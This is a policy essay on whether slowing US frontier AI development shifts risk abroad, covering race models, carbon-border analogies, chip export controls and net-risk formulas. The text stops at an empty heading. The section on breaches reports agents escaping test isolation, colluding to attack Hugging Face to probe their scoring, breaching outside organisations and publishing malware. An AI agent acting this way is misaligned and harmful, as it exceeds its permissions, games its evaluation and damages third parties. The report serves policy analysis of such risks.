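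Chinese officials have been permissive about open-weight models so far. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that they did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. But none of these was the world's most capable model, and officials may be stricter with one that is.

It is much harder to compare how well companies protect weights they want to keep private. The Future of Life Institute did not try, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting them. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights has little left to steal, but theft would matter more if it began to keep its strongest models private.

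### What the law requires and what officials enforce

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require many companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. Baidu had to wait months for approval, which shows that officials enforce this. But the rules exempt models that a company only develops or uses internally, so they would do little to prevent an accident during training or research.

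"Safety" also has a broader meaning in China. The Carnegie Endowment describes an unwavering focus there on controlling information, alongside newer concerns such as the misuse of open models. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the Chinese state's approach are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. A regulator that can delay a chatbot over its political content can also delay one that helps to build weapons, but it has to test for that danger first.

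Chinese officials have begun to pay attention to catastrophic risks, but they have mostly issued guidance. The country's main AI standards body published new versions of its safety framework in 2025 and 2026. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI for the first time, but *AI Safety in China #23* explains that the revision places no new duties on developers. According to *ChinAI #351*, a government research institute tests models for safety and issues certificates, but it only invites companies to register. In a report described by *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term.

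Binding rules have come more quickly for visible social harms. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports a Chinese ban on AI companions for children. It also describes planned standards for AI agents, some of which would limit how independently an agent can act.

American law addresses catastrophic risks more directly, but only in some states. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* notes that California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical incidents, including the theft of model weights and loss of control. The law took effect in January 2026, so there has been little time to see how strictly California enforces it. A federal executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary process for testing models' cyber capabilities.

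Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both China and the United States, the people who know how to test frontier models often lack the authority to act on the results, which belongs to officials who lack the skills to test them. China's government could probably stop a domestic developer faster than America's could, but it is unknown whether it would do so over a safety problem that threatened the country's position in AI.

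### Breaches by American companies' agents

The attack on Hugging Face that alarmed Amodei happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. According to METR's independent investigation, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to find out how the test scored them.

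The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI had one of the best grades for testing, but it took until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, to discover that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test.

Anthropic reported similar accidents later that month. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. One of the models, Mythos 5, had also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems.

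The Future of Life Institute mentions one Chinese case, in which an Alibaba agent acted without permission. Its reviewers thought Alibaba handled it properly. Chinese companies may have had other cases that they did not disclose.

American companies could have more accidents of this kind even if they were more careful, because their agents are better at hacking and the companies test them more aggressively. As Chinese models improve, their developers will face the same problem. It would be most useful to compare a Chinese and an American company working with equally capable models, but nobody can do that at the frontier while the Americans are ahead. Today's Chinese safety record may lead people to underestimate the danger if a Chinese company took the lead, because weaker models have had fewer chances to cause serious harm.

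### The Gulf and Europe

An American developer that built its next data center in Abu Dhabi would bring its own safety staff and procedures. This kind of leakage might add much less danger than if a less careful rival did the development instead. Local conditions would still matter, for instance if the host government demanded access to the model or the building was easier to break into.

There is little evidence about safety practice in the Gulf. GCSP reports that G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has a framework for examining models more closely as their capabilities pass set thresholds. That is more than most Chinese developers have published, but it does not show how G42 would behave under pressure or what it would require of a foreign company that rented its chips.

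Strict laws do not guarantee careful companies. Mistral is based in the European Union, which has some of the world's most demanding AI rules, yet it received the lowest score in the index. Some of the EU's rules apply only to the most capable models, and a company that does not expect to build one may see little reason to prepare. Those rules would matter more if an American slowdown sent Mistral enough customers and money to reach the frontier.

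### How the gap affects safety effort

A slowdown could also change how careful developers are. Carl Shulman, who argues against using up the American lead early, helped to build the best-known model of this effect. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down:

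*score = capability − safety*

The team with the highest score wins. If it chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance that its AI causes a disaster for everyone. Teams also differ in enmity, meaning how much they mind losing. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as there is no disaster. At 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than 0.2. It would rather have a 20 percent chance of winning safely than let the leader win. To prevent this, the leader lowers its safety to 0.3. The follower could then win only by giving up safety entirely, which would make a disaster certain. In general:

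*leader's safety = gap in capability ÷ enmity (at most 1)*

In this example, the risk of disaster is 70 percent. If the leader stops improving its AI for a while and the gap shrinks to 0.1, the risk rises to 90 percent. If the gap stays at 0.3 but enmity falls to 0.5, the risk is 40 percent. More teams usually mean more danger, because the best two are likely to be closer together.

This supports the warning that a slowdown could make both countries less careful by narrowing the American lead. It also suggests that better relations with China could reduce the danger as effectively as a larger lead, because halving enmity has the same effect in the formula as doubling the lead.

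### When a slower leader makes the follower safer

The same model can produce the opposite result if the law sets the leader's safety level and the follower knows that level. In the first example, the gap is 0.3, the enmity is 1 and the risk without any law is 70 percent. If a law requires a safety level of 0.45 from the leader, the follower can win with slightly less than 0.15, and the risk rises to about 85 percent. But if the law requires 0.9, the follower can win with almost 0.6, and the risk falls to about 40 percent.

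A weak rule is worse than none here because it makes the leader lose the race but leaves the follower little time for safety. A strict rule gives the follower enough time to win carefully. This would reassure someone who fears an accident, provided the follower did use the time for safety, but not someone who fears that an authoritarian country will win.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies states that compete for a new technology whose dangers they share, in a race decided partly by chance. Suppose a state far behind a careful leader has a 10 percent chance of winning if it is careful and a 40 percent chance if it is reckless, but a reckless victory has a 30 percent chance of ending in disaster. If the state considers defeat as bad as disaster, it will be reckless, because that raises its chance of winning safely from 10 percent to 28 percent.

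Now suppose that the leader slows down, and the follower's chances rise to 50 percent if it is careful and 70 percent if it is reckless. A reckless follower would win safely 49 percent of the time, slightly less often than a careful one. The follower now does better to be careful, even though the race is closer. But the former leader might become more reckless as its own chances fell, so the total risk could still rise.

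Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. In one example, two teams with an enmity of 1 each have a random capability between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, the average risk is 67 percent.

The risks behind that average vary widely. The risk is 90 percent if the teams learn that the gap is 0.1, but only 20 percent if they learn that it is 0.8, because the leader then knows it can be careful and still win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) examines the same problem for states. Inspectors who verified a slowdown would also reveal how far ahead each country was. By the reasoning in the example, this information would help most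 when the lead was large.

### What the models leave out

All these calculations assume that safety slows a developer down and that winning brings a large advantage. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that the second assumption may be false, because following is sometimes more advantageous than being first. If that is true of AI, developers have less reason to skimp on safety.

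One argument is that even in a race no country can win permanently, a larger lead gives the leader less reason to trade safety for speed. But a country that can catch up later has less reason to risk everything on getting ahead now.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but the breaches of July 2026 happened during tests, before any developer had won the race. The model also treats the teams as equally willing to accept a disaster. If Chinese developers considered loss of control less likely than American developers did, they might stay reckless however much time they had. Chinese developers also learn from the leader, so a slowdown would narrow the gap by less than it does in the model.

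Nobody has tested these predictions with data on AI companies. Researchers would need to know how much time and money each developer spent on safety as its lead grew or shrank, and companies don't publish this. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that American companies have made some safety promises conditional on what competitors do, which is what the models would predict. But a company might also weaken a promise because it had become expensive to keep.

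Concordia AI reports that as Chinese models approached the frontier in 2026, safeguards against misuse improved, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and ByteDance set up a safety department. These changes do not fit the simple view that a closer race makes everyone careless. Stronger models give companies and officials more to worry about, and that may have mattered more than the pressure to catch up.

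## Measures that limit leakage

A government that restricts an activity at home can also try to stop it from growing abroad. In climate policy, governments have done this mainly by sparing vulnerable industries the full carbon price, charging imports for their emissions, and forming groups of countries with similar rules. Each method has a rough counterpart in AI, where governments can also restrict the supply of chips.

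### Free permits, border charges and clubs

Free permits in the European Union's carbon market largely exempted heavy industry from the carbon price, according to the Centre for European Reform's *Learning from CBAM's transitional phase*. They help a company compete at home and in export markets. In a trade model by Ambec, Esposito and Pacelli (2024), the permits can even reverse leakage, but they draw more carbon-intensive producers into the market.

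The EU is gradually replacing free permits with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). Since 1 January 2026, the charge has applied to iron and steel, cement, fertilisers, aluminium, electricity and hydrogen. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods, at a price that follows the EU's own carbon price. The latest price, for the third quarter of 2026, is €82.32 per tonne of emissions (SteelOrbis, *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026*). At that price, steel whose production caused two tonnes of emissions would cost its importer about €165 extra once the charge applies in full in 2034.

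A border charge protects European producers only in Europe. A German steelmaker selling in Brazil still pays for its emissions, while its Indian competitor may not. In the model by Ambec and his co-authors, a border charge reverses leakage only if the government also refunds the carbon price on exports.

Countries can also form a club whose members adopt similar carbon prices and charge only outsiders at the border. Larger clubs leave fewer places for emissions to move to. The EU similarly deducts from its border charge any carbon price that a foreign producer has already paid. A country that taxes its own steelmakers' emissions therefore keeps money that would otherwise go to the EU. Bruegel's *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026) reports early signs that the charge is encouraging other countries to price carbon.

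### Early results of the European charge

Importers have not yet paid anything, because certificates for 2026 go on sale on 1 February 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). Most evidence about the charge therefore comes from simulations. The OECD's *What to expect from the EU carbon border adjustment mechanism* estimates that the charge reduces leakage by shifting European imports towards countries with cleaner factories. But the charge covers only about 3 percent of the EU's imports from outside the bloc. Walczak, Huremović and Rungi (2025) estimate that it could cut carbon emissions by 5.19 percent at full force, although buyers would partly switch to carbon-intensive goods that it does not cover.

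Some foreign companies responded to the EU's carbon border charge before it began. From October 2023 to the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions. *Early signs that the EU carbon border adjustment mechanism is reshaping EU–India steel trade* (Vriz, Taschini and colleagues, 2026) found that Indian steel companies with high emissions sold significantly less to the EU during this period, while those with low emissions maintained their exports. This shows that a border rule can change which companies supply a market, but the high-emission companies may have sold their steel elsewhere rather than produced less.

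Foreign producers can also send their cleanest goods to Europe and sell the rest at home, which economists call resource shuffling. According to *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026), only 0.8 percent of China's flat steel production goes to the EU. If Chinese exports had average emissions, they would face charges of about €1,385 million a year once the system was fully in force. If China reserved its cleanest products for Europe, the bill would fall to €303 million, even if total Chinese emissions stayed the same.

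Another gap is that a European manufacturer may pay more for steel while a foreign competitor imports a finished product without paying the carbon charge. On 1 December 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to extend the charge from 2028 to 417 more products made largely of steel or aluminium, and to add measures against shuffling. The extension would raise the value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion a year, according to SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension*.

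### Rules for every model sold in a market

The closest equivalent in AI to a border charge is a rule that applies to every model sold in a country, wherever the developer trained it. If the United States required the same safety tests of OpenAI and DeepSeek, American customers could not avoid the tests by switching to DeepSeek, and OpenAI could not avoid them by moving to Abu Dhabi unless it gave up its American customers.

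*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a planned British law cover foreign companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. Britain would rely on foreign regulators where it could, but keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency.

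Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold explain that a foreign developer can respond to a rule by complying, evading it or leaving the market. A developer that complies may still sell a different model elsewhere. But companies sometimes apply one market's standard worldwide, as Apple did with USB-C chargers after the EU required them. Scholars call this the Brussels effect, or the California effect when the rule comes from California.

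Josephson, in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, a student paper from the University of Chicago, applies five conditions from the legal scholar Anu Bradford:

1. The market is too valuable for companies to abandon.
2. The regulator has the expertise and power to catch and punish violators.
3. Voters and lawmakers want strict rules.
4. Companies cannot escape by moving the regulated activity elsewhere.
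5. One version for every market costs less than separate versions.

A developer with few customers in the regulated market does not meet the first condition. A Chinese company that earned almost nothing in the United States, for example, could leave that market and continue as before. Lancieri and his co-authors consider a Brussels effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term, because governments treat AI as a matter of security and economic power. They also point out that Meta and Apple delayed or withheld AI models in Europe instead of adapting them immediately.

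### Why a compute threshold may not travel

In August 2022, before any major law on frontier AI, Josephson estimated that a California rule based on training compute had about a 20 percent chance of changing what companies did elsewhere. He put the chance at about 80 percent for rules based on a system's risk, like those the EU was then planning. These figures are one author's judgement, but his reasoning shows where a compute rule is weak.

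Suppose California requires safeguards for any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer that saves copies while training a model with three times that amount can sell Californians a copy saved just below the threshold and everyone else the finished model. The earlier copy is less capable but costs almost nothing extra, so the developer has little reason to apply California's safeguards worldwide. A rule about training data would be harder to confine to California, because the developer might have to train a second model from the beginning.

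Companies could also train smaller models or, if the rule covered only training inside California, use a data center in Nevada. A rule that covered every model sold in California would also apply to those trained in Nevada, but companies could still avoid it by training smaller models. Another reason for Josephson's low estimate was a lack of public demand for limits on large models. That reason is weaker now that California and New York have passed laws on frontier developers, but companies can still sell different versions in different places.

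A government could regulate the developer instead of each model it sells, barring a company from its market if the company trained any model above the threshold without safeguards, anywhere in the world. The company could not then avoid the rule by selling only smaller models in that market. But inspectors would need to know what the company was training abroad, and a Chinese developer might refuse to tell them.

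No market rule can directly control a model that a company uses only in its own country. A Chinese developer could sell Americans a carefully tested model while supplying a stronger, untested one to Chinese customers or the Chinese army, much as China could export its cleanest steel to Europe. A developer that cared little about the American market could also use a dangerous model only for its own research.

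Open-weight models are also hard to control because people can download them without buying anything, and Caputo and his co-authors note that the resulting harm is harder to attribute to the developer. They suggest offering these developers free evaluations and safety certificates. Like free permits in the carbon market, this would lower the cost of complying but would not persuade a developer determined to avoid oversight.

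Governments would also need to decide how to treat products that contain AI. If American software companies could use only tested models, a foreign company might still sell Americans software that ran on an untested one. Extending the rule to such software would close a gap like the one the EU found with finished steel goods.

A market rule also does little to help American developers compete in other countries. The EU could solve the equivalent problem for its exporters by refunding the carbon price on exports. But if the United States capped the size of models, it could not exempt models for export without allowing the training the cap was meant to prevent.

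### Audits and compute permits

Mutual recognition of safety audits could make market rules easier for careful foreign companies to meet. Each government would accept the others' audits, so a developer would not have to repeat the same tests in every country. A government would also have a reason to set up good audits, because its companies would gain access to foreign markets.

Such a system would need checks like those the EU applies to deductions for foreign carbon prices. According to SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, producers seeking credit for actual payments must give an independent certifier records of what they paid, and subtract free permits and refunds. Judging whether an AI model is safe is much harder than checking a payment. Unless countries agree on common tests and a right to repeat them, a country could attract developers by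 offering easy audits.

Christoph, who supports mutual recognition, would also use independent evaluations in his proposed market for compute permits. A regulator would decide which training runs needed permits, and evaluators would set each developer's multiplier, the number of permits it needs per unit of compute. For example, a careful developer with a multiplier of 0.5 would need 50 permits for 100 units of compute, while a careless one with a multiplier of 2 would need 200. The regulator would enforce the limit through random audits and rising penalties.

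A permit system in a single country could cause as much leakage as any other cap. The government could give free permits to developers that might leave, but if it issued too many, the cap would hardly slow anyone. The EU issued too many permits in its early carbon market, and their price crashed.

A country that slows AI development could require permits for every model sold in its market, including foreign ones, if training the model took more than a set amount of compute. This would work like a border charge on compute. Cloud companies already measure each customer's compute use, which could help auditors check developers' figures. However, a developer could split its training into smaller jobs to stay below the threshold, and foreign developers with their own chips could conceal how much compute they used.

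### Controls on chip exports

Unlike market rules, which affect what foreign developers can sell, export controls affect what they can build. If Chinese companies cannot buy more advanced chips, gaining customers and investors will do much less to expand their frontier training. Controls can therefore lower the leakage rate even if they were in place long before the slowdown.

Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress (IFP) of how much compute the United States and China would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add 10 times as much. If the United States also allowed sales of advanced chips, the ratio would fall to about 2. IFP also describes a scenario in which very large exports give China more compute than the United States.

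These ratios apply only to new compute, so the effect on the American lead depends on how much compute each country already has. Suppose the United States starts with ten times China's compute and its total grows 3.3-fold in a year, the recent worldwide rate. IFP estimates that each doubling of the American compute advantage adds about 3.25 months to the lead.

| Scenario | New US compute relative to China's | Total US compute relative to China's after a year | Lead from compute alone |
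|---|---|---|---|
| No smuggling | 31× | 19× | 14 months |
| Usual smuggling | 10× | 10× | 11 months |
| Sales of advanced chips | 2× | 2.6× | 4.5 months |

In this example, selling advanced chips to China shortens the United States' lead by about six months, which is more than the 3.5 to 5 months of delay that Lifland estimated for Amodei's waiting period. The reduction could be larger, because American companies cannot use the chips that are sold to China.

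IFP made its projections before 2026, so they show how much the choice of policy could matter, not how many chips China received. When Alexander wrote in late 2025, the Trump administration had repeatedly considered direct sales of advanced chips. He argued that the agency responsible for stopping smuggling had far too little money, with only about $50 million a year for its work on chips.

Opponents of export controls say the controls encourage China to make its own chips sooner. Alexander replies that China has long wanted to be self-sufficient and would keep developing its own chips even while using American ones. He accepts that a very large American lead could make the Chinese government treat chips as its top priority instead of one of several. Since Chinese chip production may eventually catch up, controls would support a short slowdown better than a long one.

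Others argue that scarcity forces Chinese researchers to use their chips more efficiently. Alexander doubts this, because researchers in both countries already have strong reasons to save compute, and he sees no evidence that Chinese models need less of it. Controls may also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate, which matters most if the planned slowdown needs China's agreement.

### Rented chips and stolen models

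Controls on selling chips do not necessarily stop a developer from renting them in another country. The United States could close this gap by requiring cloud companies to identify their customers and refuse large training jobs from restricted developers. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a rule that covered their foreign data centers would reach much of the rental market. For data centers with other owners, the government could make the same checks a condition of buying American chips.

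Developers could try to evade such a rule by renting through shell companies or splitting a training run between several providers. Cloud companies would find it hard to distinguish training from other heavy use without looking closely at their customers' work. A strict rule could drive away legitimate customers, while a loose one would let restricted developers keep training. During a slowdown, the same checks would need to cover American developers, who could otherwise rent compute abroad that they could not use at home.

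Stolen model weights would undermine even perfect chip controls, although running a stolen model for many users still takes a lot of compute. Requiring companies to wait before releasing a model increases the risk of theft. A 90-day wait, for example, would give a foreign government 90 more days to steal the model while it was still ahead of anything on the market. Defences against distillation would not prevent this, because they protect a model's answers and not its weights. A law that requires a long wait should therefore also require strong security from the day training begins.

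## Counting net global risk in a cost-benefit analysis

Export controls and market rules can reduce leakage but are unlikely to eliminate it. A government considering a slowdown therefore has to judge whether the slowdown would remove more risk at home than it added abroad, and whether the net reduction would be worth the cost. Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's total expected gains and losses with those of the alternatives. An analysis that counted only the risk removed at home would overstate the benefit of a slowdown if leakage was positive and understate it if leakage was negative.

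### Official rules on side effects

Risk-risk analysis compares the target risk, which a policy aims to reduce, with the countervailing risks the policy creates, much as a doctor weighs an illness against a drug's side effects. In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) collected case studies and argued that American campaigns to protect health and the environment too often created new dangers. They wanted regulators to consider all the risks together instead of one at a time.

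A countervailing risk is a risk offset if the same people face the same kind of danger from a new source, and a risk transfer if the danger passes to other people. If leakage makes it more likely that a foreign model will help someone start a worldwide pandemic, that is a risk offset, because people in the country that slowed down could die too. If a faulty AI system causes a power cut in Abu Dhabi instead of Ohio, that is a risk transfer. A government that cares only about its own residents can ignore the power cut, but it still has to count the risk of a pandemic.

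American agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, according to Robinson, a Harvard researcher. Their main guidance is Circular A-4, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues. Under the 2003 version, agencies have to consider a rule's direct effects and also any important countervailing risks, such as light trucks becoming less safe because of a fuel-economy standard. They should focus on costs and benefits to US citizens and residents, and report effects outside the country separately.

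OMB (2023) considered the wording on foreign effects unclear, because events abroad can also harm Americans. Under a revised circular, an agency could often still focus its main analysis on Americans, but it might need to estimate harm that reached them through a rule's effects on foreigners. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that the final text covered both effects on American strategic interests and effects that arise through a rule's impact on foreign entities. Leakage fits this description well, since a Chinese developer that grew because of an American cap would be a foreign entity whose growth affected Americans.

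The revision lasted little more than a year. In January 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version (Federal Register, 2025). By May, OMB was again referring agencies to the 2003 text. Agencies must therefore still count countervailing risks, but they have less guidance on risks that begin abroad.

The same order told agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they proposed a new one, and to keep the total cost of new regulations well below zero in 2025. A budget of this kind counts what companies pay to comply, but leaves out the risk that a rule removes at home and the risk that it adds abroad. The order exempts regulations related to national security, and an AI slowdown might qualify.

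Circular A-4 covers agency regulations, not laws, so Congress could order a slowdown without any cost-benefit analysis. If Congress left the details to an agency, the agency would normally compare its first rule with a world without the law, so its analysis would include the effects of the whole slowdown.

### The social cost of carbon

American officials have argued for years about standing, which determines whose gains and losses an analysis counts. Much of the argument concerns the social cost of carbon, a dollar estimate of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Federal agencies have used estimates of the damage from greenhouse gases since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). Some members of Congress doubt that the method follows federal guidance, while others think the estimates are too low.

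Suppose that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $50 of damage worldwide, $6 of it in the United States, and that a new rule would cost $20 for each tonne it prevented. The rule passes a cost-benefit test that counts damage worldwide (global standing) but fails one that counts only damage in the United States (domestic standing).

Some people who care mainly about Americans still favour the global figure. Economists including James Stock and Robert Stavins told OMB that if the United States took global damage into account, other countries might do the same, which would benefit Americans. A group of business organisations replied that this rarely happens and that other countries have a well-known incentive to free ride by enjoying the benefits of American cuts without making their own. OMB decided that agencies should judge in each case which response was more likely.

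Blomquist, who reviewed the draft for OMB, thought Americans might be willing to pay something for a better chance of an international agreement. But he stressed that negotiation and compliance are uncertain, and he wanted the main analysis to focus on costs and benefits to US citizens and residents within the country's borders.

If China responded to an American AI slowdown by slowing its own developers, leakage would be negative. If it free-rode, carrying on exactly as before, leakage would be zero. Free riding is therefore a weaker objection to a slowdown than it may seem, although it would still shrink the American lead.

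One commenter wanted agencies to count foreign cuts only if a binding agreement required them. OMB disagreed, and said that agencies should predict foreign policies using the same standards of evidence they use for the policies of American states. By that standard, an analysis of an AI slowdown could include a Chinese response without a treaty if there were enough evidence to predict one.

The Trump administration has taken a much narrower view of climate damage. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025), then the acting head of OMB's regulatory office, told agencies to consider only the domestic effects of greenhouse gases unless they had to consider more. He expected them to put a dollar value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. He argued that too much was uncertain, including future economic growth in every country and the effects of new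 technology, and that weighing such doubtful figures against more concrete costs would mislead the public.

Clark's memo does not apply to AI, but the risk of an AI catastrophe is even harder to estimate than climate damage. An agency that followed his reasoning would put no dollar value on the benefits of a slowdown or on the harm from leakage. It would still have to decide whether the slowdown was worth its cost, and leaving the risk out of the analysis would in effect value it at zero.

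### Why domestic standing does not remove leakage

Suppose a model helps someone release a virus that kills 1 percent of people everywhere. About 80 million people die, including 3.4 million Americans, whether the model came from California or Hangzhou. If a slowdown makes an American model one percentage point less likely to cause this disaster, it saves 34,000 American lives on average. If leakage makes a foreign model 0.4 percentage points more likely to cause it, 13,600 more Americans die on average.

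Leakage cancels 40 percent of the benefit in this example whether the analysis counts everyone in the world or only people in the United States, because the narrower count reduces the gain from the slowdown and the loss from leakage in the same proportion. But the narrower count makes the slowdown harder to justify, because American companies and their customers would bear much of the cost, while most of the people saved would live elsewhere.

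For local accidents, the share of a slowdown's benefit that leakage offsets can depend on standing, meaning whose welfare the analysis counts. A domestic analysis would treat moving a dangerous data center from Ohio to Abu Dhabi as an improvement, even if an accident remained just as likely and would hurt as many people. But if a hostile authoritarian government gained a military advantage, Americans might suffer more than people in most other countries, so leakage could weigh more heavily in a domestic analysis than in a global one.

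### The net-risk formula

Suppose a restriction cuts development at home by *D* units, each of which carries a risk *h*. It removes a risk of *D* × *h* at home. If the leakage rate is *L*, development abroad rises by *L* × *D* units. Each of those units carries a risk of *r* × *h*, where *r* is the relative danger of development abroad. The restriction therefore adds a risk of *L* × *D* × *r* × *h* abroad. Subtracting the added risk from the removed risk gives:

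*net reduction in global risk = D × h × (1 − L × r)*

The part in brackets is the share of the home benefit that remains after leakage. For example, a cap might cut 100 units at home, each with a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which removes one percentage point of risk. If leakage is 20 percent and development abroad is twice as dangerous, 20 extra units abroad each carry a 0.02 percent chance and add 0.4 points. Global risk then falls by 0.6 points, or 60 percent of the reduction at home. If leakage is 60 percent, the added risk is 1.2 points, and global risk rises by 0.2 points.

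The gain disappears when *L* × *r* equals 1, so the break-even leakage rate is 1/*r*. If development abroad is twice as dangerous, the cap increases net global risk when leakage exceeds 50 percent.

| Leakage rate | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 | *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20% | 110% | 120% | 140% | 160% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 90% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 60% | 70% | 40% | −20% | −80% |
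| 100% | 50% | 0% | −100% | −200% |

The table gives the net reduction in global risk as a percentage of the reduction at home. A higher relative danger increases both the harm from positive leakage and the benefit from negative leakage, because each unit of foreign development added or prevented carries more risk.

A single value of *r* can mislead when work moves abroad in several ways, because an American company that relocates may be more careful than a rival that wins its customers. It is more accurate to multiply each channel's leakage rate by its own relative danger and add the results. These figures are invented:

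| Channel | Leakage rate | Relative danger | Share of the home benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Displacement | 20% | 3 | 60% |
| Less to copy | −15% | 3 | −45% |
| Total | 15% | | 25% |

Three-quarters of the benefit remains. Multiplying the total leakage rate of 15 percent by a relative danger of 3 would have left only 55 percent.

The formula also assumes that a slowdown does not make development in the rest of the world more or less dangerous. Suppose that foreign developers already create five points of risk, and a cap removes one point at home without any leakage. If the narrower gap leads those developers to take fewer precautions and their risk rises by a tenth, the added half point cancels half the benefit. If they instead adopt safety techniques that American researchers discovered during the slowdown, and their risk falls by a tenth, the benefit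 grows by half. An analysis should estimate this effect separately and add it to the formula's result.

### When the risks do not add up

Adding the risks from domestic and foreign development counts some cases twice, because a catastrophe could begin both at home and abroad. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent from development at home and 5 percent from development abroad, and the two are independent, meaning that one happening doesn't change the chance of the other. The chance of avoiding both is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent, so the global risk is 14.5 percent rather than 15 percent.

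Suppose a slowdown lowers the risk at home from 10 to 6 percent, but leakage raises the risk abroad from 5 to 7 percent. The chance of avoiding both becomes 0.94 × 0.93, or 87.4 percent, so the global risk falls from 14.5 to 12.6 percent. That is a reduction of only 1.9 points, compared with four points at home, and leakage accounts for nearly all of the difference. Subtracting the two-point rise abroad from the four-point fall at home gives two points, which is close to the exact figure.

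Adding the changes in home and foreign risk works much less well when the risks are large. Suppose the risks are 50 percent at home and 60 percent abroad, and a slowdown changes them to 30 and 72 percent. The global risk rises slightly, from 80 to 80.4 percent, even though the two changes add up to a fall of eight points. Making home development safer helps only if foreign developers avoid a catastrophe, and in this example they usually don't.

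The risks might also have a common cause. Developers in both countries use similar methods, and some train on the outputs of each other's models, so their models could share a hidden flaw. In the extreme case, any flaw that causes a catastrophe in the more careful country also causes one in the other, and global risk equals the higher of the two countries' risks. The slowdown that changed the risks from 10 and 5 percent to 6 and 7 percent would then reduce global risk from 10 to 7 percent, or by 3 percentage points instead of 1.9.

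A common cause can also make a slowdown useless. Suppose a slowdown lowers the risk at home from 10 to 6 percent but raises the risk abroad from 12 to 13 percent. If the risks are independent, global risk falls from 20.8 to 18.2 percent. If they have a common cause of this kind, global risk rises from 12 to 13 percent, because the higher risk abroad determines it. The best use of a slowdown would then be to find the flaw and tell everyone how to fix it.

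The calculation is different again if the danger comes only from whoever first builds an AI powerful enough to give its owner a decisive lead. Global risk then depends on who wins and how careful the winner is:

*global risk = (home's chance of winning × risk if home wins) + (rival's chance of winning × risk if the rival wins)*

Suppose the home country has an 80 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent risk of causing a catastrophe if it does, while the rival's risk is 30 percent. Global risk is 8 + 6, or 14 percent. A slowdown halves the home country's risk to 5 percent but reduces its chance of winning to 60 percent. Global risk becomes 3 + 12, or 15 percent.

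This can happen even if leakage is zero, and the net-risk formula would then overstate the slowdown's benefit by counting the full reduction in risk at home. In this example, the slowdown makes the world safer only if the home country keeps at least a 64 percent chance of winning. If the rival used the extra time to reduce its risk from 30 to 20 percent, global risk would fall to 11 percent, and the slowdown would be worthwhile even if the home country's chance of winning fell to 60 percent.

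Someone who also fears authoritarian rule would have to add that outcome to the calculation.

### What existing AI studies leave out

No published cost-benefit analysis of an AI slowdown appears to include an estimated leakage rate. Gan's model comes close by calculating a global probability of catastrophe, but the only leakage channel it includes is copying. Lifland's forecasts for Anthropic's delay and the proposed waiting period are estimates of time, not risk. Alexander estimated how safety rules would affect the American advantage in compute, but not how much extra development they would cause abroad.

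Gan's approach could help an analyst estimate the effect of copying, and Lifland's could help estimate how much a law would delay development at home. The analyst would still have to guess how customers, investors and foreign governments would respond, and how dangerous the additional development would be.

### Mistakes that distort the result

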